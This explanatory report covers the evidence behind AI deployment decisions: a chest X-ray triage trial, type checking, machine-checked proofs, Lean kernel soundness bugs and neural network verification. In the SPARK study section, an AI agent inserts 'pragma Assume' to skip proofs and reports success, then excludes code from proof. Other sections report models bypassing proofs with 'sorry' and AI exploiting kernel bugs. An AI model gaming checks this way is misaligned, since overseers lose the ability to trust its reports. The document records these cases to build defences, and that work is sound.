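# How Proof, Testing and Institutional Review Support Decisions to Deploy AI Systems

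## What a deployment decision asks of the evidence

A deployment decision is the choice to allow, restrict, refuse or withdraw a particular use of an AI system. Hospitals, banks, courts, software companies and regulators make these decisions using three broad kinds of evidence. Mathematical proof can settle whether software has a precisely stated property. Observing a system in a test suite, a trial or ordinary use gives an estimate of how it behaves. An institution such as a court or a regulator can examine whether a use is lawful and who is accountable for it.

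A hospital might consider buying software to flag urgent chest X-rays. Normally the images wait in a queue until a radiologist reads them. The software analyses each one as it arrives and moves the suspicious ones to the front. Before switching it on, the hospital needs to know whether the software picks out the right images, and whether patients fare better when it does. It also needs to know who is responsible for a missed cancer, and what would make it turn the software off.

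The first two questions can have different answers. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of such a tool at five NHS trusts (the public bodies that run hospitals in England). The tool already had European approval as a medical device, and earlier tests had found it accurate, according to a companion study, *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*. The trial team randomly switched prioritisation on or off each day and analysed 93,326 X-rays. On days with prioritisation, the median wait for a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34.1. The median time to a CT scan, the more detailed scan that follows a suspicious X-ray, was 53 days either way. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference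 that chance could easily produce. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said in an announcement by his London hospital trust, UCLH (2026), that the delay came from the steps after the report: telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the meeting of specialists.

The other two questions are mostly matters of law and management. In the European Union, member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply a new Product Liability Directive, which covers AI and other software and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault (Covington, 2025). As for stopping, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to monitor it and, when a risk appears, to inform others and suspend use, according to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). For AI covered by existing EU product law, such as medical devices,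 those duties do not start until 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Neither law specifies how many missed cancers should lead a hospital to stop using an AI system.

### Specifications and oracles

Checking whether software does what it should requires a specification, which is an exact written statement of what the system must do or must never do. Part of one already exists for scan-flagging software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defined this type of product in its *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). The software notifies clinicians that an urgent image is waiting, but it does not point to a location in the image or remove cases from the reading queue.

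That last condition makes a good specification because a programmer can state it exactly and check the code against it. "Flag the scans that need urgent review" is much harder to specify, because nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what every early cancer looks like. For that requirement, the hospital needs an oracle, which is a rule, program or person that marks an output right or wrong.

In medicine, the oracle that software is checked against is usually a person, and people miss things. The AI and the radiology report disagreed on 30.3% of the LungIMPACT X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing to act on in 21,511. But of the 558 lung cancers that doctors diagnosed during the study, 53 were in patients whose X-ray the AI had flagged as abnormal and the radiologist had reported as normal. A hospital that scores the software against the radiologist's report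 would count those 53 flags as errors. To score against the eventual diagnosis instead, it would have to wait, in those cases for a median of 106 days. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, relays the FDA's point that in breast screening, too, a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

The choice of measure also matters. The FDA requires evidence of "effective triage" and gives improved time to review as an example. The LungIMPACT tool achieved a very similar improvement, but patients did not get their diagnoses any sooner.

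### Capability and authority

A good score against a good oracle is evidence of what a system can do, but authority to use the system for a given purpose is a separate matter. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, gives the example of a machine that can run a warehouse on its own but does not thereby have permission to operate with the same independence in a care home. The FDA's rule applies the same distinction to scans. It lists as a risk that clinicians might use the notifications to make a diagnosis, which is outside the intended use however accurate the notifications are.

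Moving scan software to another hospital can change what it is able to do as well as what it is permitted to do. The FDA lists unintended patient populations and incompatible imaging hardware among the sources of inappropriate notifications. *ARC* therefore oversimplifies for this software when it treats capability as fixed and only permission as dependent on the setting. The effect of setting on capability is one reason to decide about a whole installation. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, argues that the decision should be about a configured system, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and operating context. *R-BED* is a proposed method that nobody has yet validated empirically. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) likewise recommends against automatically applying a finding from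 one evaluation to a different workflow, population or jurisdiction.

The FDA reasoned similarly in April 2026, when it refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt several types of radiology software, including triage tools, from review before sale. The petition would have let manufacturers judge for themselves what a device's risks required. The FDA replied that clearance for one device may not show that its maker is competent to build the next. It had some evidence for this. Over several years, it had put on hold every submission that it eventually cleared under one product code, each time partly because of problems with performance testing or results, although many of the manufacturers had received an authorisation before.

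Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that understanding a model's internals provides useful evidence but should not be the deciding condition for granting it authority. They compare this to licensing a surgeon, which requires evidence of competence in a defined role, monitoring of outcomes and a procedure for withdrawing the licence, but no theory of how she thinks. By contrast, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that regulators and companies treat current assurance methods as more conclusive than they are, and recommends including some narrow kinds of evidence from model internals in regulatory submissions. The two positions are compatible on the main point, since neither treats inspection of the internals as enough by itself.

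### Three classes of check

Konrad and colleagues sort checks into three classes. Formal checks are decisive, but only inside a specified formal system. They include proof assistants (programs such as Lean or Isabelle that check each step of a proof), type checkers (which reject code that mixes incompatible kinds of data), cryptographic checks and the rules of a game. Empirical checks give probabilistic answers from observation. They include clinical trials, A/B tests (randomised comparisons of two versions of a product on its live users), crash statistics and post-market surveillance (the systematic collection of evidence about a product's performance and harms after release).

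The third class is institutional review, labelled "social-normative" in the paper. A court, regulator, auditor or other body examines whether a use of AI is lawful, justified and accountable. This review matters most where a decision affects someone's rights, opportunities or liberty, as in credit, hiring, welfare and criminal justice. Much of it depends on contestability, the ability of an affected person to obtain reasons, challenge a decision and have it corrected.

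The classification comes from a position paper that also proposes a way to score deployments. The classification is useful because it separates questions that people tend to merge. The hospital could use a formal check to show that no scan drops out of the queue. Only an empirical check can show whether patients do better, and neither check determines who is liable.

A test suite is a fixed collection of inputs with a rule for marking each output right or wrong. Konrad and colleagues class test suites as empirical because even a suite with high coverage is incomplete, although each test ends in a definite pass or fail, much as a proof assistant accepts or rejects a proof.

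Most systems have too many possible inputs to test them all. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take more than half a million years. X-ray images have vastly more possible inputs than that. If the function passes ten thousand tests, we know it works for those ten thousand inputs. The user cares about the rest, and concluding that it works for them is an inference from a sample, with the usual weaknesses. Testing can amount to a proof only when a system has so few inputs that a tester can try every one. For example, three on-off switches have eight settings, so eight tests are enough if nothing else affects the output.

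Engineers already use this distinction. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, advise developers to turn each requirement into tests and mathematical properties. A tester compares outputs with expected results and must then judge whether the tests covered the range of inputs well enough. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification for every input the specification covers. If a property does not hold, the method typically produces a counterexample.

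### Four questions for any piece of evidence

For any class of evidence, a decision-maker can ask exactly what claim it supports, which inputs or people the claim covers, what assumptions it depends on, and how long the evidence stays valid. Srivastava addresses the last question by giving each item of evidence an expiry date and a record of the configuration it applies to. A relevant change to the system can invalidate the evidence before that date.

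Suppose the hospital's engineers prove that the queue software never removes a scan before a radiologist has reported on it. The proof covers every scan and every possible output of the AI, including wrong ones, which no trial could do. It depends on the proof checker, the compiler and the hardware all working correctly. The components a proof depends on in this way are called its trusted base. The proof does not limit how long a scan can wait. A scan could sit at the bottom of the queue for six weeks while flagged scans keep arriving above it, and the software would still meet its specification. The FDA lists this kind of delay to other patients among the risks. The theorem remains true for the version of the code it describes, but someone has to check the proof again after an update.

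In the LungIMPACT trial, the AI was available on all days and only the prioritisation varied, so the comparison cannot show what AI analysis of an X-ray adds in itself. The title of a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*, is therefore broader than the result. Woznitza and colleagues describe the absence of an effect of prioritisation as conclusive, which seems fair for time to CT scan but a little strong for time to diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of average times to diagnosis runs from 0.83 to 1.16, so the data are compatible with prioritisation making diagnosis about a sixth faster or a sixth slower.

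The trial covered adults whose family doctors or other primary care staff had requested an X-ray, and more than half of the X-rays came from one trust, Leicester. The result also depends on how busy those hospitals were. England's national pathway calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and only 477 of the scans in the study met that limit. An earlier study by members of the same team combined immediate reporting with same-day CT, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. A hospital with free scanner slots therefore cannot assume it would get the LungIMPACT result.

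The result also does not extend to other emergencies. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, describes a deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding in the brain fell from 512 minutes to 19. Minutes matter in such cases, but faster detection does not by itself show that patients did better. The trial tested version 4.0 of a product called qXR between July 2023 and December 2024, and its result would need to be reassessed if the product changed substantially or the pathway were reorganised.

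The same questions have different answers for a court ruling. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to consider COMPAS, a proprietary score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, subject to limitations and cautions. The ruling does not establish that the scores are accurate, and it binds only courts in Wisconsin. It rests on the assumption that judges will heed the cautions. It stays valid until a higher authority, a later court or the legislature changes the law. Konrad and colleagues cite later research in which COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than a model with two inputs, or than the pooled guesses of lay people. Those findings are a reason to revisit the permission, but they cannot change the law by themselves.

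*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) organises evidence differently, ranking it by strength on two ladders. The first ladder covers internal validity, the degree to which a model's behaviour comes from its intended design and not from a confounding factor. Its four rungs, from weakest to strongest, are simple accuracy scores, checks across the design process, formal proof, and a combination of causal, robustness and uncertainty tests. The second ladder covers external validity, the degree to which behaviour carries over to other people and settings. Its five rungs run from simulation and benchmarks, through tests in realistic settings and tests that draw on the model's internals, up to continuous monitoring in use. Maghool and Ceravolo designed the scheme for finding bias and call it a first attempt. It is visibly unfinished, since the text mentions a fifth level of internal validity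 that is missing from the ladder.

The scheme is a useful warning against treating a benchmark score as evidence about a hospital ward. But ranking evidence before specifying the claim it should support causes problems. Maghool and Ceravolo put experiments with control groups on the two lowest rungs of external validity, reasoning that an experiment is an artificial environment. Yet LungIMPACT had a control group and took place in working hospitals, on patients in ordinary care. Monitoring, the top rung, would have shown how long diagnosis took with prioritisation on, but not how long it would have taken with prioritisation off. Neither ladder covers whether a use is lawful or who is accountable when a cancer goes unreported.

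## Machine-checked proof and type checking of software

Type checking is a light form of machine-checked proof that many programmers use every day without thinking of it as proof. A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number, a piece of text or an amount in euros. In languages such as Java, Rust and TypeScript, a type checker works out the type of each expression in a program and rejects the program if it mixes incompatible types. The type checker is usually part of the compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run. It checks the program before anyone runs it, and the result covers every input because it depends on the types of the values, not the values themselves.

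### What types can and cannot rule out

Suppose a bank's software has a payment function that starts like this:

`pay(recipient: AccountId, amount: Euros)`

Suppose a payment function expects an account number of type `AccountId`. If a programmer passes it an invoice total of type `Dollars`, the compiler reports an error, whatever the amount. But every account number has the type `AccountId`, so if the programmer passes the account number of last month's supplier instead of this month's, the program compiles and pays the wrong company.

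Even the currency check works only because someone defined separate types for euros and dollars. A lot of code stores both as plain numbers, so the compiler can't tell them apart. Ordinary types don't prevent arithmetic mistakes either. If the software stores a balance as a signed 32-bit count of cents, the largest possible balance is €21,474,836.47. In Java, adding one cent to that gives about minus €21 million, which is still a valid value of the same type.

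Programmers can also switch the check off. TypeScript has a type called `any` that is compatible with almost every other type, so a programmer who relabels the dollar total as `any` can pass it to the euro function. Rust has `unsafe` blocks for memory operations that the compiler cannot check. These exceptions are useful because programs have to read data from networks and call older code whose types the compiler cannot determine. But a program that passes the type checker may still contain unchecked parts, and anyone relying on the result should search for them.

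Language models write code one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and nothing in that process enforces the programming language's typing rules. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that tests, after each proposed token, whether the unfinished code can still become a well-typed program. If it cannot, the checker sets that token's probability to zero and draws another. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` needs text. The checker blocks a comma but allows `.toString()`, which converts the number to text. An ordinary type checker cannot do this because it works only on complete programs.

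The method cut compile errors by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises, when models wrote functions or translated them from Python. The share of programs that passed the exercises' tests rose much less, by a relative 3.5% for writing and 5.0% for translation. It rose by 37% when models were asked to repair programs that did not compile.

The results for Qwen2.5 32B, the most accurate of the six models at writing functions, explain the gap. Of its 636 attempts at the HumanEval problems, about 130 were wrong, but only 17 of those failed to compile. With the type constraint, about 116 were wrong and 2 failed to compile. In another case, a model's function for finding a number's largest divisor returned nothing for some inputs. The constraint forced the model to add a statement. It added `return 1`, which was correct, but the type checker would also have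 accepted an incorrect statement such as `return 7`.

AI-written programs often still fail their tests after their type errors are fixed. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) collected 86,726 AI-written programs in C, C++, Java and Rust that either failed to compile or hit an error while running. Mismatched types made up about 43% of the compile errors in Java and Rust, and about a fifth in C and C++. The researchers then gave models feedback and up to two more attempts. For type mismatches, the new program passed all its tests in only 7.8% of cases. In another 58.5%, the mismatch was gone but the program still failed its tests.

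Arithmetic overflow, the problem with the bank balance, accounted for 44% of the running errors in Rust and only about 4% to 5% in the other three languages. The gap is probably due to how the languages handle overflow, rather than to the models being worse at arithmetic in Rust. Rust's debug mode stops the program when a number overflows, whereas in C, C++ and Java the program usually carries on with a wrong number. The study left out programs that ran and gave wrong answers, so it did not count those cases. It also tested older and smaller models, such as GPT-4.1-mini, on competition problems, so its error rates are a poor guide to the best current models.

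### From a specification to a checked proof

A programmer has to state more than the types to rule out overflow or a wrong result. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the specification, code and proof that a verified program needs. A function's specification gives its inputs and outputs and the conditions they must satisfy.

The specification for a function that moves money between two accounts might require the amount to be positive and no larger than the sender's balance. It might also require that, when those conditions hold, the function lowers the sender's balance by that amount, raises the recipient's by the same amount, and changes no other balance. The code subtracts the amount from the sender's balance and then adds it to the recipient's.

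From these, a verification tool generates proof obligations, which are statements that must all be true for the code to meet its specification:

- **The sender's balance never goes below zero.** This follows from the requirement that the amount is no larger than the balance.
- **The recipient's balance never exceeds the largest number the software can store.** This is false. The tool might give a counterexample in which the recipient already has the maximum balance and receives one more cent.
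- **The sender's balance falls by the amount.** This looks obvious, but it is false if the sender and recipient are the same account. The code takes the money out and puts it back, so the balance does not change.

The programmer can fix the last two by adding requirements or by changing the code to handle those cases. The proof then covers every permitted pair of accounts and every permitted amount. The function can still pay the wrong person, because the specification doesn't state who should receive the money. A better specification could require the recipient to match the payee on an approved invoice, and a proof could cover that too. But no proof about the code would show whether someone had forged the invoice.

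There are two common ways to prove an obligation. Tools such as Dafny, Verus and GNATprove pass it to a solver, a program that looks for values that would make the obligation false. If the solver establishes that there are none, the tool marks it as proved. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI model writes the proof, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks it.

Because the proof assistant's kernel checks the proof, it should not matter who wrote it. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who moved from formal methods to random testing because proofs did not scale, thinks this makes proof assistants a very good match for language models. Proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and around 165,000 lines of proof, and reproving it after its developers added one feature took about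 a person-year.

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues found that off-the-shelf models could produce code with an accepted proof for 82% of their specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Those figures are now old, since Donaldson reports that models suddenly became much better at writing proofs in late 2025. Anthropic has since announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

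### What the lean-zip proof covers

One of the first substantial programs that AI agents wrote and proved correct is lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reproduces one of its main theorems, which is that if any data smaller than one gigabyte is compressed at any compression level, decompressing the result will succeed and return exactly the original data. Lean (2026), in slides from June, gives a later version in which the caller chooses the maximum size.

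This guarantee is strong but narrow. A compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. Other lean-zip proofs deal with the compression format. The round-trip theorem also does not cover damaged or malicious files that lean-zip's compressor did not produce, and it puts no limit on time or memory.

In April 2026, the blogger at kirancodes.me tested the program by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of random or altered inputs to try to make it fail. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, the AI agent running the tests, would not give up when it saw that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs. It found no memory faults in the verified code but found two faults elsewhere.

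The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses to allocate memory and read files. To make room for *n* bytes, the runtime allocated *n* + 24. A 156-byte ZIP file could list a size of 2^64 − 1 bytes for its contents, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Adding 24 made the number wrap around to 23, so the runtime set aside 23 bytes and tried to read far more into them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and every proof about a running Lean program assumes that the runtime works.

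The other fault was in lean-zip's own archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. The parser accepted the size in the header without checking it, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about the parser. The blog post is slightly inconsistent on this point, since it says so only after describing the stripped-down program as purely verified code.

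The fuzzing tools checked for crashes and memory errors. They would not have detected a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes, so the clean result for the verified code is good evidence of memory safety but not a separate test of the round-trip theorem. Lean's type system probably accounts for much of the memory safety, as the agent concluded without information about the proofs.

In February 2026, Symbolic Software and CE Labs also disagreed about the boundary between verified and unverified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries. CE Labs replied that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Both could be right, since a library can contain verified and unverified parts. But a customer who installs the library runs all of it, so they need to know which parts the proofs cover before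 deciding to deploy it.

### Defects that passed every proof

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports a larger experiment at the German security company secunet. AI agents wrote cryptographic code, secure networking software and a messaging client in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for verification. Philipp gave general direction and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs. The verification tool GNATprove discharged all 49,280 proof obligations, some of which were for a component written by humans.

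The total mixes different guarantees. For some components, including the AES encryption code and the hash functions, GNATprove proved that the code computes the result specified by a mathematical model. For all the network protocols and nearly all the code designed to resist quantum computers, it proved only the absence of run-time errors such as overflow or reading outside an array. Two of the defects Philipp describes were in code with this weaker guarantee.

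One defect was in FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. FrodoKEM packs the bits of a message into a series of numbers, and how many bits go into each number depends on the version. The agent's encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version. The mistake caused no run-time error, so every proof obligation passed. The smallest version also passed its known-answer tests, which compare the program's output with published correct answers, but the same kind of test on the larger versions exposed the defect.

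The other defect was in SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Both computers calculate their encryption keys by joining several pieces of data in a fixed order and scrambling the result with a hash function. The agent swapped two of the pieces. Every obligation passed, and so did the opening exchange, which does not use the affected keys. But the first encrypted message failed when Philipp's system communicated with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Testing the agent's program against a copy of itself would probably have missed the defect, because both copies would have made the same swap.

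The encoder seems to be a case of a missing specification, because there was no formal statement of the correct encoding for the agent to get wrong. Philipp presents it slightly differently, as a correct proof of a wrong specification. Wrong specifications do occur. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of theirs by hand and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy, in some cases because the human author had left out part of the intended behaviour. A missing specification is easier to spot, because it shows up as a gap in the list of what has been proved. To find a wrong one, someone has to compare it with the standard or the user's needs.

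Philipp argues that if standards bodies had published their standards as machine-readable specifications, the swapped key would have caused a proof obligation to fail. This suggests that proof could have caught the swapped key, although he also writes that it could not have caught either defect.

Some properties need a different kind of check. For example, encryption code can compute the right answer and still reveal a secret through the time it takes to run. Philipp used two measurement tools to test for such leaks and required several components to pass before accepting them. These tests did not prove that the components were free of leaks.

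The agents also tried to get around the proofs. In an early version of one component, the agent could not complete some of the required proofs, so it added `pragma Assume`, a command that makes GNATprove treat a statement as true without proof, and reported success. Human review caught this. Philipp forbade using the command that way, but the agent later began excluding sections of code from proof altogether. He could not ban that too, because code that handles network connections legitimately needs it, so he relied on instructions and human review instead of an automatic check.

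Bursuc and colleagues saw similar behaviour. They had to screen each answer for known ways of bypassing the proof, such as Lean's `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, and for other cheating strategies the models came up with. A proof requirement is therefore only as strong as the control over who can change the specification, the settings and the list of code to check.

### The trusted base

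Even a valid proof of the right specification depends on a trusted base, the components assumed to work correctly. For a Lean program, these include the kernel, the compiler, the runtime, the operating system and the hardware. The memory fault reported on kirancodes.me was in the trusted base. The SPARK study has a similar gap because GNATprove analyzes the source code, but an unverified compiler produces the program that runs.

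The proof itself depends most on the kernel, which must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim. If it accepts one contradiction, such as 0 = 1, someone can use ordinary logic to derive anything from it, including a "proof" that a faulty payment function is correct. Lean's designers kept the kernel small partly for this reason. *Lean4Lean* (2024) states that nobody had reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, over its release history.

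Lean (2026) announced a fix on 22 July 2026 for a bug in the Lean 4 kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. But the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs from people or systems that might be dishonest.

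Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the famous Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was bogus. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug.

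In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes an explanation of the bug by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. Lean allows programmers to define one type of data inside another, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. When the kernel processed some of these definitions, it built an auxiliary type. If the data did not use one of the definition's parameters, that parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it. The bogus proof contained an invalid expression in that unchecked parameter.

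This bug was more serious than the one from 22 July because it also worked against comparator, as Lean (2026) confirmed. It defeated another common safeguard, Lean's list of the axioms behind a theorem. An axiom is a statement that a proof takes as true without proving it, and the list shows, for example, when a proof contains `sorry`. NVD's *CVE-2026-72844 Detail*, the US government's record of the vulnerability, confirms that the false proof carried no axioms. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) demonstrated Lean accepting 0 = 1 under its strictest checking setting and reporting no axioms.

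In September, the security company Trail of Bits reported a different kind of flaw. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte extract starting at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gave an empty result, but the compiled version returned the entire text. Lean's optional `native_decide` command lets a proof use the result of running compiled code. Trail of Bits combined the two results to derive a contradiction, and from it a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

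The kernel worked correctly here. Using `native_decide` adds the compiler to the trusted base, and Lean records this as an extra axiom. That axiom appeared in the list for the bogus theorem, so a reviewer who checked the list would have had reason to be suspicious. The same check would have found nothing wrong with the Collatz proof.

### How well the safeguards work

The Lean developers pushed a fix for the Collatz bug an hour after the report. They fixed the memory-safety part of the flaw that Trail of Bits found in about three hours, and the mismatch between the two answers within five days. But a fix does not recheck proofs that people have already accepted. Brossard recommends that organisations using Lean for security-critical work run their existing proofs through the corrected kernel. He points out that some certification schemes for security products require formal proof at their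 highest levels, so a bug like this could undermine a certificate until someone repeats the check.

Independent checkers offer more protection because a false proof has to get past more than one program. Several groups have written their own versions of the Lean kernel, including nanoda, in the Rust programming language, and lean4lean, in Lean itself. The Collatz proof did get past a week-old version of nanoda, but through an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. Brossard treats this as evidence that rechecking was not enough in this case. De Moura concludes more optimistically that independent checking still works, provided that people use current versions, because the proof needed a different bug in each program.

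De Moura's reading fits the July case better. On 21 August, Lean (2026) disclosed a more worrying case in which both the official kernel and nanoda had accepted the same bogus proof. The developers believe that lean4lean did not have that bug, but it did have the Collatz bug because its code for that part of the kernel was ported from the official version. Separately written checkers can make the same mistakes, especially if they share a design.

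Lean (2026) listed several more soundness fixes on 10 August, one of which also affected users of comparator. OpenAI's internal models found at least one of the problems that Lean fixed later that month, and an OpenAI agent wrote two separate exploits for it. The current versions of nanoda caught both.

These bugs probably make little difference to a programmer who is trying to write a correct proof. Lean's normal interface would have caught the invalid expression in the Collatz proof. To exploit the bug, someone had to write a program that sent a specially constructed definition directly to the kernel, which seems unlikely to happen by accident.

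The risk is different when an AI agent is trying to get a proof accepted. The SPARK agents had already shown that they would weaken a check to make it pass. According to Brossard, de Moura expects more cases like the Collatz one and said that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". It therefore seems sensible to treat AI-written proofs as potentially hostile, checking them in a separate process with up-to-date versions of more than one kernel, as well as looking at their axioms.

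### When AI writes the code to be deployed

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, November 2026) describes a system built on this assumption. AI agents write all the code and proofs, and a human reviews only the specifications. Once a specification passes review, the system prevents the agents that write the code from editing that specification. A different agent reruns all the checks from a clean start, and each program comes with a list of everything a user still has to trust.

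The system also requires a solver that finds no counterexample to supply a certificate, a list of small steps that another program can check. For example, suppose that *x* and *y* can each be true or false, and four conditions must all hold: "*x* or *y*", "*x* or not *y*", "not *x* or *y*", and "not *x* or not *y*". If *x* is false, the first condition requires *y* to be true and the second requires it to be false, so *x* must be true. But then the third condition requires *y* to be true and the fourth requires it to be false, so no combination works. A checker can confirm each step without searching through the possibilities, so it can be much simpler than the solver.

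For most kinds of certificate, Philipp's agents wrote two checkers and proved both correct. The work revealed soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including z3, which was also part of the trusted base in the SPARK study. These defects are a good reason to ask for certificates, though they do not show that any of the 49,280 earlier results was wrong.

In the new system, an early version of one checker still passed verification after it was deliberately changed to print "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate, because the proof covered the checker's reasoning but not the message it gave the user. Philipp extended the proof to cover the choice of message. When he planted defects to test the system, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the surrounding tools, which protect the specifications and enforce the process, let defects through in six places,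 which he then fixed. These tools still run under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

A bank considering AI-written payment software could reasonably rely on a proof for a property such as "no transfer creates or destroys money". But it would need to read the specification, confirm that the AI agent could not change it, and find out which parts of the software have no proof. It would also need to test those parts, preferably against software that a different team wrote. Philipp warns that an agent that writes the code and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both.

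The time required is becoming less of an obstacle. Philipp estimates that one component took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer doing comparable work by hand, though he describes this single comparison as illustrative. A full run of the proofs in the SPARK study takes hours, so a company could repeat it before each release. However, Donaldson notes that renaming a variable can make a solver-based proof fail, and that engineers at Amazon Web Services have reported deployment delays because of such brittleness.

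If the payment software also uses a neural network to detect fraud, the bank could prove that the software holds every payment the network scores above a given threshold. That proof would not show that the network gives fraudulent payments high scores.

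## Proofs about the behaviour of neural networks

The fraud-detection network is a program made of simple steps. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. The bank can inspect every weight, so in principle it can prove statements about the network's output.

The first difficulty is deciding what to prove. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian in a camera image or an early cancer on an X-ray, or which sentences amount to harmful advice. Developers instead train the network on labelled examples, which give the right answer only for the inputs they contain.

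The number of cases is also a problem. A neuron that replaces negative totals with zero is either on or off. Even a very small network of 300 such neurons therefore has up to 2^300 combinations, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Narrow properties

Researchers mostly prove properties that are much narrower than "recognises pedestrians". The most common is local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every input close to a given one. For an image, "close" might mean that no pixel's brightness changes by more than 2/255 of the full range. Such a proof does not show that the answer is right. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, the proof could show that it makes the same mistake for every copy of the image altered within that limit.

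*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems that verification tools tackle in an annual contest. In one set, the tool must check whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves only slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set is partly about medical chatbots that give harmful advice. Its creators rephrased sentences in various ways and converted each version into a list of 30 numbers. The tool must prove that a small network puts every point in a box around those versions into the same class. A rephrasing that nobody generated could fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the program that turns sentences into numbers.

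Specifications are easier to write when the inputs have a clear meaning. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network's five inputs describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, so engineers can write rules about these inputs directly.

Training a classifier to be more robust can also make it less accurate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes image classifiers trained to be provably robust. One, trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255, was right on 83.5% of test images, and a tool could prove robustness for 66.0%. For a classifier of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

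### How a tool bounds the output

Suppose a network has two inputs, *x* between 0.9 and 1.1 and *y* between 0.4 and 0.6. It has two neurons:

- *h1* = max(0, *x* − *y*)
- *h2* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)

The network's score is 2·*h1* − *h2*, and we want to prove that the score is always positive.

The simplest method works out a separate range for each quantity. The value of *x* − *y* ranges from 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 to 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, and *x* + *y* − 1 has the same range. Neither can be negative, so *h1* and *h2* both lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The lowest possible score then appears to be 2 × 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1, and the highest 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1. Since that range includes negative numbers, the proof fails.

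But the score can never actually be −0.1. For *h1* to be 0.3, *x* must be 0.9, and for *h2* to be 0.7, *x* must be 1.1. The separate ranges ignore the fact that both neurons depend on the same *x*. A better method keeps the formulas:

2(*x* − *y*) − (*x* + *y* − 1) = *x* − 3*y* + 1

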